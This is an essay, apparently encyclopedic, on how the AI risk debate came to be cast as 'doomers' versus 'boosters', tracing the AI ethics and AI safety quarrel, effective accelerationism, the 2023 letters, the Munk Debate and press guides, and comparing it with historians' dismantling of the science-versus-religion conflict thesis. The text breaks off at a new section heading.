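# Doomers and Boosters: How the AI Risk Debate Was Divided into Two Camps, and What the Division Hides

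## What "doomer" and "booster" mean in the AI debate

People disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, but journalists, politicians and company executives often describe the debate as a fight between "doomers", who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and "boosters", who promote AI and play down its dangers. This two-camp frame spread with the public argument that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and by September 2026 news organisations were publishing guides to the debate under headlines that named the two camps.

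### The vocabulary of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. People who see AI as a risk of this kind worry mainly about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people. Researchers and commentators disagree about how close the best current systems come to AGI and whether superintelligence would follow.

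Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. It is hard because engineers train modern systems, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the outputs score well, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Engineers cannot simply read from those settings what a system will do in a situation they never tried. Pessimists argue that with a superintelligence, people might not get a chance to correct their first serious mistake, since they could not count on outwitting or switching off something far more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, they hold that nobody knows how to ensure alignment, so anyone who builds a superintelligence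 with methods like today's will kill everybody.

AI safety is the research community concerned with making AI systems reliable and controllable. The phrase once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), but many people now associate it with worry about catastrophe. Funding partly explains the shift. Over a decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade leading institutions that AI might threaten humanity's survival, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

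AI ethics is the research community concerned with harms already under way, including bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. One of its best-known works is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" to compare language models to birds that talk but know nothing. Other researchers have cited the paper around 8,000 times, according to *The left is missing out on AI*, a Transformer article critical of its influence. Commentators sometimes cast AI ethics and AI safety as another pair of rival camps, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*.

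Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* places them at one pole of opinion in Silicon Valley and describes them as wanting no interference from government or from safety concerns they consider overhyped. The online movement is called "effective accelerationism", usually shortened to e/acc. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) recounts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has often posted the abbreviation and that he issued a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023. At least some accelerationists therefore chose their name, unlike most people called "doomers" or "boosters".

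### Who calls whom a doomer

"Doomer" covers at least three beliefs, which AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes. The first is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe this, and in 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The second, held by Yudkowsky among others, is that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The third is that extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting. Hardly anyone in the AI debate believes this, although "doomer" does suggest fatalism in arguments about climate change.

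Attempts to make these labels more precise have not caught on. Insiders talk about "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe, and Rob Bensinger has proposed calling people "AGI-wary" if theirs is roughly 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" if it is 20 to 80%, and "AGI-grim" if it is higher. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* records an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). Khan said she was an optimist but, when pressed on whether that meant zero, answered that it was more like 15%. Her answer shows why somebody might want such a scale, since 15% makes her a doomer by the loosest definition even though she called herself an optimist.

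A person's estimate of the risk also does not determine what they think should be done about it. Two people who both say 15% may disagree about whether to halt the research, regulate it or continue carefully, and AISafety.info complains that talk of "doomers" tends to confuse the question of how likely doom is with the question of what to do. Even people in the community the word describes do not agree on its meaning. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that its writer assumed a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several other definitions.

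Most people who use the word "doomer" in public are opponents of those it describes. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of holding back American progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The word also appears in the press. In October 2026 the magazine Quillette published an interview with Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI field, under the title *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran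 Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

People called doomers tend to object. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2025 podcast interview reported by Lichtenberg. In the same conversation, Amodei applied the word to others, calling the argument of certain "doomers" that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and their position "intellectually and morally unserious". People seem to use the word for those more pessimistic than themselves. Even the best evidence that people described as doomers rarely call themselves that is thin. *Some reasons to not say doomer* offers it as an impression, and adds that people surrounded by others who share their views may not need a label.

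### Who calls whom a booster

"Booster" works in much the same way, except that critics of the industry are the ones who use it as an insult. Ed Zitron, in *How to Argue with an AI Booster*, promises readers the tools to "fight back against the AI boosters in your life". He defines a booster as a fan, like a football fan with a house full of merchandise and a mood that depends on Sunday's result. Carrigan (2025) quotes this definition in *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’*. He is himself a critic of language models, but he fears that "booster" will come to mean anyone who does not share the whole critique, and then anyone who willingly uses the technology.

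That shift resembles the one in "doomer", from someone who thinks extinction highly probable to someone who worries about it at all. Watters writes in *The Booster Shot* that there is no point in arguing with boosters, because it is like arguing with "addicts or cultists". Accelerationists similarly call the people who warn of doomsday a "cult".

The two insults come from separate disputes. Zitron, who says "booster", argues that generative AI is much less disruptive than its fans insist, a view doomers reject. Sacks and the political committees, who say "doomer", are defending an industry against regulation. A person could consistently use both words, and some do.

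### A guide to the "AI wars"

On 15 September 2026 the news agency AFP published a who's who of the debate, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Euronews published its own version the same day, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), which set Amodei against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. AFP's guide has two camps in its headline but three in its text: doomers, accelerationists and what AFP calls "a cautious middle". The word "booster" appears only in the headline.

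AFP says that most doomers now come from AI companies, universities, or both. Its leading example is Amodei, who left Altman's OpenAI because he thought it was not taking the technology's dangers seriously enough, then co-founded Anthropic. AFP also includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, because they led the warnings that followed ChatGPT, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky is the furthest from the industry. He is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

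AFP contrasts them with Andreessen and Sacks, investors with influence in the White House; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator and argues that safety rules would crush small companies; and Huang. It also includes Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio and has spent years calling their fears of extinction overblown. LeCun fits awkwardly because the others want AI to go faster, or at least want government out of the way, while AFP's stated reason for including him is his view of the danger. Someone can think the danger is small without wanting AI to go faster.

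AFP places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle. It notes that OpenAI talks about AI's dangers while still accelerating, and that the other three have long experience talking about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum.

The first odd thing about this map is that its most prominent doomer runs one of the largest AI companies in the world, which was heading for a historic stock-market flotation when the guide appeared. AFP reports that critics call this hypocrisy. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang went further a few days later, putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, calling the industry leaders who warn of one "irresponsible" and suggesting they had ulterior motives. Suspicion is reasonable where so much money is at stake. Elon Musk was reportedly preparing to launch his own AI laboratory when he signed the 2023 call for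 a pause.

Amodei explains his position by saying that the danger and the promise of AI are both large. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years, and Amodei told the 2025 interviewer that this gave him his sense of urgency about what AI could do for medicine. He called himself one of the most bullish people about how fast AI will improve, and wanted regulation because he thought the risks were arriving faster than the means of handling them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he again denied having been too negative and pointed to essays in which he had given the benefits equal space. Whether or not one believes him, his position is coherent, and it is odd only if "doomer" must mean someone who opposes AI.

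The other oddity is that the middle consists entirely of corporations, with no officials, academics or ordinary users. The guide places companies there for how they handle Washington and doesn't mention how likely they think a catastrophe is. On that question the middle is less moderate than it looks. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) reports that in the week before the guide came out, Altman joined Amodei and Musk in urging a slowdown, and that the executives cited existential risk. By the usual definition, the head of AFP's leading cautious company was talking like a doomer.

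The guide omits researchers who study current harms, though *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) lists immediate societal risks as one of four narratives that researchers have found in AI news.

### Yglesias's objection

The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2024) argues in *What the AI debate is really about* that, outside a handful of internet personalities, relatively few people who raise safety concerns are saying that humanity is doomed. He compares AI to electricity. An unregulated power industry would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls the people who want to regulate utilities "electricity doomers". His point is that a powerful technology can ruin us if we are careless with it, so we should be careful.

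The claim holds up well even among the gloomiest voices. The closest they have come to declaring defeat is a post by Yudkowsky on 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls that it announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and declared it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. Three years later, under a title beginning with "If", Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody had yet built a superintelligence and people could still prevent it. The objection is weaker in suggesting that these voices are marginal. By 2026 AI safety groups were paying popular video makers to carry the message, and Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, was telling strangers in bars, still with a hedge, "I think we might all die."

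Yglesias also thinks that most of the people usually called optimists are not especially cheerful about superintelligence, because they do not believe it is coming. He calls them "normalizers". Some think AI is a bubble, some want to get rich from start-ups and some worry about algorithmic bias, but all of them expect AI to be another wave of technology, like mobile phones or social media. LeCun's presence among the accelerationists makes more sense on this reading, and so perhaps does Huang's 0%. Andreessen's manifesto fits less well, though Yglesias allows for a few true accelerationists. If he is even half right, much of the apparent clash between fear and hope is a disagreement about whether AI far more capable than people is coming at all.

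This leaves several questions. How did such ill-fitting labels come to organise the debate? Historians inherited a similar story, of a long war between science and religion, and have largely rejected it; do their reasons also apply to AI? Are doomers and boosters really opponents, or do they share a belief in AI's power that their critics reject? Who holds the views that neither label describes? Do surveys of experts and the public show two groups of opinion or something messier? If the two-camp frame is wrong, has it harmed research or lawmaking?

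## How the AI debate came to be told as a fight between two camps

Years before anyone sorted them into doomers and boosters, people who worried about AI had formed two other groups that quarrelled with each other. One worried about what AI systems were already doing to people, and the other about what far more capable systems might do later. The debate was not usually described as caution against speed until late 2023, and that new division split one of the older groups.

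### Near-term against long-term

The older quarrel goes back at least to the middle of the 2010s. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "futurists", who wanted attention to go to the radically transformative AI that might come, and "presentists", who wanted it to go to the AI that existed or soon would. Baum traces the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The presentists emerged in the lean period that followed, when such predictions had failed and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems. The argument intensified after deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, began to produce striking results, and after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), with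 help from celebrities, led more people to take the long-term worry seriously.

The backlash came from two directions. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that such worries distracted people from the racism and sexism in existing algorithms. Ng thought the distant future was too uncertain to be worth planning for, while Crawford wanted something done about discrimination, so they had little in common beyond dismissing worries about future AI. Baum noticed this mixture and proposed instead to distinguish people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from those who pursue it for the good of society, which would have put some futurists and some presentists on each side. The press guides of the following years did not adopt his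 idea. Baum also mentions a similar divide among nanotechnology researchers, so perhaps any field with a speculative future tends to split this way.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) thought the division itself was a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* they described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one working on problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that the two groups needed each other, because policies and collaborations developed now could shape the long-term outcome, and people working on present problems could benefit from thinking about the long term. Relations had not improved a year later, when *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) described hostility on both sides, with some people calling long-term concerns an overblown distraction and others replying that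 those concerns dwarfed any near-term problem.

Both groups had reason to dislike this vocabulary. A founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute complains in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that "long-term safety" assumed existential risk was far off, and that "short-term safety" lumped AI ethics together with work on self-driving cars, an almost entirely separate field. Bristow and colleagues object that "near-term" makes people who study bias sound short-sighted, although bias will be around for the foreseeable future.

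The general press had its own version by August 2022, when Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, told Vox's readers that some teams worked on AI ethics, mainly privacy and bias, and others on AI alignment. Three months later, just before the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a talk at the University of Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström (2024) opens *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* with this anecdote. So there was already a story about two camps when ChatGPT arrived, but in that story both camps were trying to prevent AI dangers, and neither was made up of boosters.

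### The letters of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, published in March 2023, asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out on 31 March that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Yudkowsky thought a pause was too little and called in Time magazine for a worldwide shutdown, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. When a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, he said that it "remains to be seen" but "could be".

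Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry. According to Bristow and colleagues, they objected that the letter paid too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms that the industry was already causing. Their objection puzzled outsiders, since a pause in training would have restrained companies these critics distrusted. But many ethicists believed that stories of apocalypse exaggerated what AI could do and so helped companies to sell it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who had worked on a proposed AI Bill of Rights, described the excited claims about ChatGPT as part of an "organized campaign of fearmongering". Some ethicists had also lost their jobs in the industry. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, after she pointed out the risks of ever-larger language models,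 and by April 2023 Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off their own ethics staff while news coverage of future harms grew.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. None of them had signed the pause letter, and they probably preferred the statement because it did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. The ethicists already suspected that such warnings served the companies issuing them, and they took the signatures as confirmation. Bristow and colleagues list several ways the warnings can help these companies, including by telling regulators that they should be terrified and that only the industry can save them. In June the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

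Commentators in these months mostly saw a quarrel among AI's critics. Fortune's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) reported the complaint that people who should have been natural allies were increasingly fighting each other, to the benefit of vested interests. A Washington Post guide from April, which ITPro Today reprinted, listed four factions: AI safety, "AGI believers", doomers and ethicists. It used "doomer" only for those who, like Yudkowsky, were sure of catastrophe, and listed other safety researchers separately. The AGI believers, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, were very excited about human-level AI but also cared about safety. None of the four factions wanted safety researchers out of the way.

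### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of the "stochastic parrots" paper). CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that Melanie Mitchell had opposed the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a very similar motion on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021.

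Munk Debates polls its audience before and after each debate, and the team that moves more people wins. Before this one, 67% agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post by a viewer who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, first reported that support had fallen to 61%, but the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The headline of an article in The Hub, which Munk Debates (2023) reposted, was also accurate but gave the opposite impression, that the crowd thought AI posed an existential threat, "although a few were persuaded otherwise". Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the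 email, so the three-point swing may mean nothing.

The winners agreed on the motion but on little else. According to the viewer's notes, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, although important pieces were still missing. He thought engineers would build it safely, considered disaster about as likely as a fatal asteroid, and worried that too much caution would stifle innovation. Mitchell thought AI would remain subhuman for a long time and that talk of extinction drew attention away from risks that were real now. The viewer, who was unhappy with the result, speculated that this mixture had helped their side because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage. The debate had put two kinds of presentist, the engineer and the social critic, on the same side, as the old quarrel had done with Ng and Crawford.

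### Bender's objection, and the three-sided maps

In July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, objected to how journalists were describing the quarrel after two of them asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In her reply, excerpted by OODA Loop, she argued that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, so the word implies a unity that never existed.

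The history supports Bender's objection to the word "schism". Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory and, in its present form, to a community that formed around existential risk. In many cases the two had never really dealt with each other. Aaronson's confusion shows only that a newcomer could mistake them for one field. Their concerns do overlap, which is a reason for them to cooperate now, but the overlap is not evidence of a common origin. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still uses the word "schism", and supports it with the finding that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one community or the other. The same pattern would also be expected of two fields that were never joined.

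Other observers in 2023 also thought that two was the wrong number. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the LessWrong forum, sorts people into boosters, doomers and realists, and attributes the public's confusion to the debate not being two-sided like those over abortion or gun control. In this scheme, boosters and doomers agree that something like AGI may be only years away and that realists do harm by refusing to see it. Boosters and realists agree that extinction is not a serious danger, as LeCun and Mitchell did in Toronto. (LeCun does not fit this definition of a booster perfectly, since he thought that important elements of superhuman AI were still missing.) The post, which argues for a third group, is also an early example of "booster" paired with "doomer".

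In September 2023 Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Nathan Sanders described a different set of three camps in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Their "doomsayers" fear extinction and talk about safety. Their "reformers" talk about ethics and integrity, and point to racist policing, software that marks down women's CVs and the low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. Their "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and some, in the writers' view, for the money. Schneier and Sanders say openly that they agree with the reformers, and this affects how they describe the doomsayers. But their article is a useful record of how the debate looked at the time. Schneier and Sanders could still call the ethicists the doomsayers' "most prominent opponents", and they put Altman among the warriors.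 People who simply wanted to go faster appear only in passing, in a quotation from the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to meet our challenges by accelerating technology.

### Autumn 2023: caution against speed

Within three months accelerationists had replaced the ethicists as the doomers' opponents. The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a play on "effective altruism", the movement to do as much good as possible, which supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* describes e/acc as a response to effective altruism's caution and partly a joke at its expense. Guillaume Verdon, an e/acc proponent, held that failing to accelerate was the real existential risk. The movement was already gaining followers online when Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 and gave it a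 rich and famous ally.

Andreessen's list of enemies did more than his argument to change how people divided the debate. The British magazine Prospect quotes part of the list, which includes "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Even if ethicists and safety researchers despised each other, an investor who objected to being slowed down could treat them as a single obstacle. Piper had seen two factions working to prevent AI dangers, whereas Andreessen opposed them as one group.

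On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it, but journalists described a larger conflict. By 24 November Waite (2023) had written about "the two tribes fighting for the future of AI" in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, an article for the magazine Dazed. Prospect's columnist explained the affair as a contest between board members who thought AI could destroy humanity and accelerationists who thought it would save lives. Some accounts called the accelerationists "boomers".

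This story had some basis. AFP's 2026 guide, carried by eNCA, still describes the affair as a coup by safety-focused colleagues, and Prospect says that several board members did fear extinction. But the story depends on Altman being an accelerationist, and he had signed the extinction statement less than six months earlier. The board's public explanation also did not mention the dangers of AI. Prospect wrote only that a debate between schools of thought "appeared" to lie behind the drama.

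Unlike the quarrel between ethics and safety, the affair also had a single event, a famous man, a great deal of money and a winner. No ethicist had a part in it. After that the pairing appeared regularly in the press. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) titled its February account "AI's doom or boom" and set Andreessen and e/acc against the doomers. In March The New Yorker ran Andrew Marantz's "O.K., Doomer". Robin Hill, a computer scientist, cited it that year on the blog of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, in a post that begins "Some of us are doomers. Some of us are boosters." By then the two words were familiar enough for Hill to define herself against both. She called herself a "blasé Boomer", in the generational sense, and predicted that people would learn to live with the technology and get over the hype.

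### Did AI ethics drop out?

The headlines tended to leave out the people who study bias and labour, as Waite's two tribes and AFP's three groups in 2026 both do. The articles themselves were more mixed. Prospect's columnist described doomers and accelerationists mainly to turn readers' attention to the rich-world slant of the texts that companies use to train their models. Religion News Service, covering the attack on Altman's home in 2026, built its article around Émile Torres, a philosopher who with Gebru had accused both camps of belonging to the same family of ideas. Reporters still called the ethicists, but as commentators on the dispute and no longer as a party to it.

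Among researchers, the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety continued. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, described an emerging conflict of identities between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about its future ones. When they revised the paper in September 2024, they listed e/acc among many other groups and acknowledged that new narratives had appeared. They kept the ethics and safety quarrel at the centre because they thought it still affected how people framed the debate and how much people working on AI trusted each other. *PRISM* (2025), a paper proposing a method for alignment, counts accelerationists, doomers and "near-termers", an old name for the ethicists that they had reason to dislike. AI ethics had lost its place in the popular story, but researchers still counted it as one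 of the groups in the debate. Its losses inside the companies had begun earlier, with the layoffs, so the new story can't be blamed for them.

### A book, a firebomb and a resignation

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, introduced "AI Doomers" who wanted to put the brakes on AI. The Washington Post's guide had applied the word in 2023 to people who were certain of catastrophe, and now it also referred to a campaign.

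In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home before sunrise. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, and he faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. Religion News Service reports that he had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview in January and named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

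AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", but he also laid some of the blame on the accelerationists. Andreessen wrote on the same day that people who preach an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. Each man blamed the opposing camp, at least in part. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded that June, Jasmine Sun, a writer who follows the many factions around AI, grouped the attack with the shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. She described both as outbreaks of a wider "AI populism", whose adherents see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everybody else's expense. What the suspect had said about himself fits the doomer reading better. But a good deal of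 public anger about AI, such as the protests and votes against data centres, has little to do with superintelligence, and neither Yudkowsky nor Andreessen accounted for it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month. AFP published its guide the same month and presented Anthropic's chief executive as its leading doomer. Dividing the debate into two camps therefore puts Coxon on the same side as the employer whose conduct prompted the warning. It leaves out disputes between people who both fear extinction but disagree about whether one of them should be building AI.

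Euronews published its own guide in thirteen languages, not all of which kept the English labels. The Spanish, German, Italian and Polish headlines left "doomer" and "booster" nearly unchanged. The French headline called the two sides alarmists and supporters, and the Turkish one called them prophets of disaster and friends of speed. The Portuguese version called the doomers *céticos*, or sceptics. In English, "sceptics" usually means people who doubt that AI is very powerful, so Portuguese readers who took the word that way would have thought Yudkowsky held the opposite of his actual view.

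### Why two camps?

Yes/no debates don't seem to fully explain the two-camp story, though they are the most obvious cause. The format can group people who disagree, as the 2023 Munk Debate did when it made LeCun and Mitchell joint winners despite their incompatible views. But Munk Debates had asked almost the same question in 2021 without creating any camps, and at least one writer who watched the 2023 debate counted three sides. By November, the press still treated LeCun's wing as the doomers' opponents but had forgotten about Mitchell's.

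The insults matter more, because the people who use an insult decide how widely it applies. In April 2023 the Washington Post used "doomer" for one small group, which it distinguished from AI safety. In September Schneier and Sanders used "doomsayers" for all "the A.I. safety people", including Hinton and Bengio. By 2026 AFP had applied "doomer" to Amodei. Each use included people with milder views than the last. But insults were common before 2023 and did not produce these camps. Bristow and colleagues collected the ones that ethicists and safety researchers had used on each other. Ethicists called worries about extinction a fetish, a pseudo-religion and, in the historian David Brock's phrase, "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. Safety researchers complained of colleagues who dismissed large language models as "spicy autocorrect", and some compared work on present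 harms to moving the deck chairs on the Titanic. These insults hardened a different division, the one between ethicists and safety researchers.

The press has its own reasons to like extremes. Bristow and colleagues suggest that extinction makes sensational copy and also lends a publication some gravity, because readers tend to take pessimists for intelligent and optimists for naive. A Fortune headline from the week before the Munk Debate included both extremes. Taylor's (2023) *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* went on to quote LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". Headlines are weak evidence, though, since anybody can pick a striking one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* lists four narratives, which suggests that press coverage is not limited to two sides. The guides suggest, more narrowly, that editors simplify the debate and reporters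 do not. The Washington Post's guide and the text of AFP's both described more than two groups, and only AFP's headline reduced them to two. People who read only headlines, or posts about headlines, get the two-camp frame.

Everyone agrees that companies have an interest in the story, but they disagree about what that interest is. According to critics on the ethics side, extinction talk makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and keeps regulators busy with imaginary machines instead of copyright or pay. Accelerationists, according to AFP, accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Both accusations are about motive, which is hard to prove, and neither can fully explain the story, because Good was warning about machines that surpass us half a century before there was an AI industry to profit from it. Funders have not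 always kept to one camp either. The investor Peter Thiel, whom AFP describes as a close ally of the accelerationists, gave $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years and has since distanced himself from its views.

Three of these four explanations describe things that hardly changed between 2016 and 2024. Newspapers already liked extremes, researchers were already insulting each other, and debating societies have always asked for a yes or a no. If these were enough, the two camps would still be Crawford's and Bostrom's. The commercial interests changed in 2023. ChatGPT had made AI a business in which a six-month delay could cost a fortune, and for the first time a group of wealthy, vocal investors objected to every kind of caution, whoever recommended it. Because they opposed all of it, they needed only one word for their opponents, and the OpenAI affair gave the press a story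 that fit this division.

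## How historians took apart the war between science and religion

Journalists have divided the AI debate into doomers and boosters for only about three years. Historians have had far longer to study a similar story, the conflict thesis, which holds that science and religion have fought each other since antiquity and that science keeps winning. Historians have largely rejected the thesis, but most other people have not. A joke in the cartoon *Family Guy*, recalled in History for Atheists' *The Great Myths 16* (2025), depends on the audience already believing it. The characters visit a world without Christianity and find it a thousand years more advanced.

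### Draper and White

John William Draper was a New York chemist who did early work in photography and later turned to history. His *History of the Conflict between Religion and Science* (1874) traced a single struggle from when Christianity gained political power to his own day. It outsold every other book in a series of about a hundred on science. In his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, the historian Bernard Lightman (2019) counts fifty American printings in about fifty years and twenty-one British editions in fifteen.

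In the *Preface* to his book, which SermonIndex reprints, Draper explained that he usually gave the orthodox view first and then its opponents' view. He had not thought it necessary "to pay much regard to more moderate or intermediate opinions", since in such conflicts "it is not with the moderates but with the extremists" that an impartial reader is mainly concerned. He thought the extremists decide the outcome. He therefore said little about Protestants, whose opposition to science had rarely gone beyond disapproval, or about the Greek Church, which he believed had always welcomed new knowledge, and wrote mainly against Rome. He still called the book a history of the conflict between religion and science, although by his own account one of the great branches of Christianity had never fought science.

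In the 1860s Andrew Dickson White and the philanthropist Ezra Cornell founded Cornell University under a charter that kept it out of the control of any religious sect, and clergymen across New York State denounced it. In the preface to his main book, which appears in Teaching American History's *The Warfare of Science with Theology*, White recalls a minister who told a synod that the naturalist Louis Agassiz was "preaching Darwinism and atheism" at Cornell. Agassiz was a devout theist and, in White's words, the last great opponent of Darwin. After failing to reassure his critics, White answered them in December 1869 with a lecture in New York on "The Battle-Fields of Science". Over the next quarter of a century he expanded it into a short book and then into a much longer one, *A History of the Warfare of Science with Theology in Christendom*, which filled two volumes when it appeared in 1896.

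In his short 1876 book *The Warfare of Science*, White claimed that interference with science for the supposed good of religion had harmed both, and that free inquiry had benefited both, with "not one exception" in history. But in the same book he called the belief that science and religion were natural enemies a "most unfortunate conviction", which the Church's mistakes had forced on many noble minds. In 1896 he explained that Draper "regarded the struggle as one between Science and Religion", whereas White thought science was fighting "Dogmatic Theology". He expected science, having beaten theology, to go "hand in hand with Religion".

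### The flat earth

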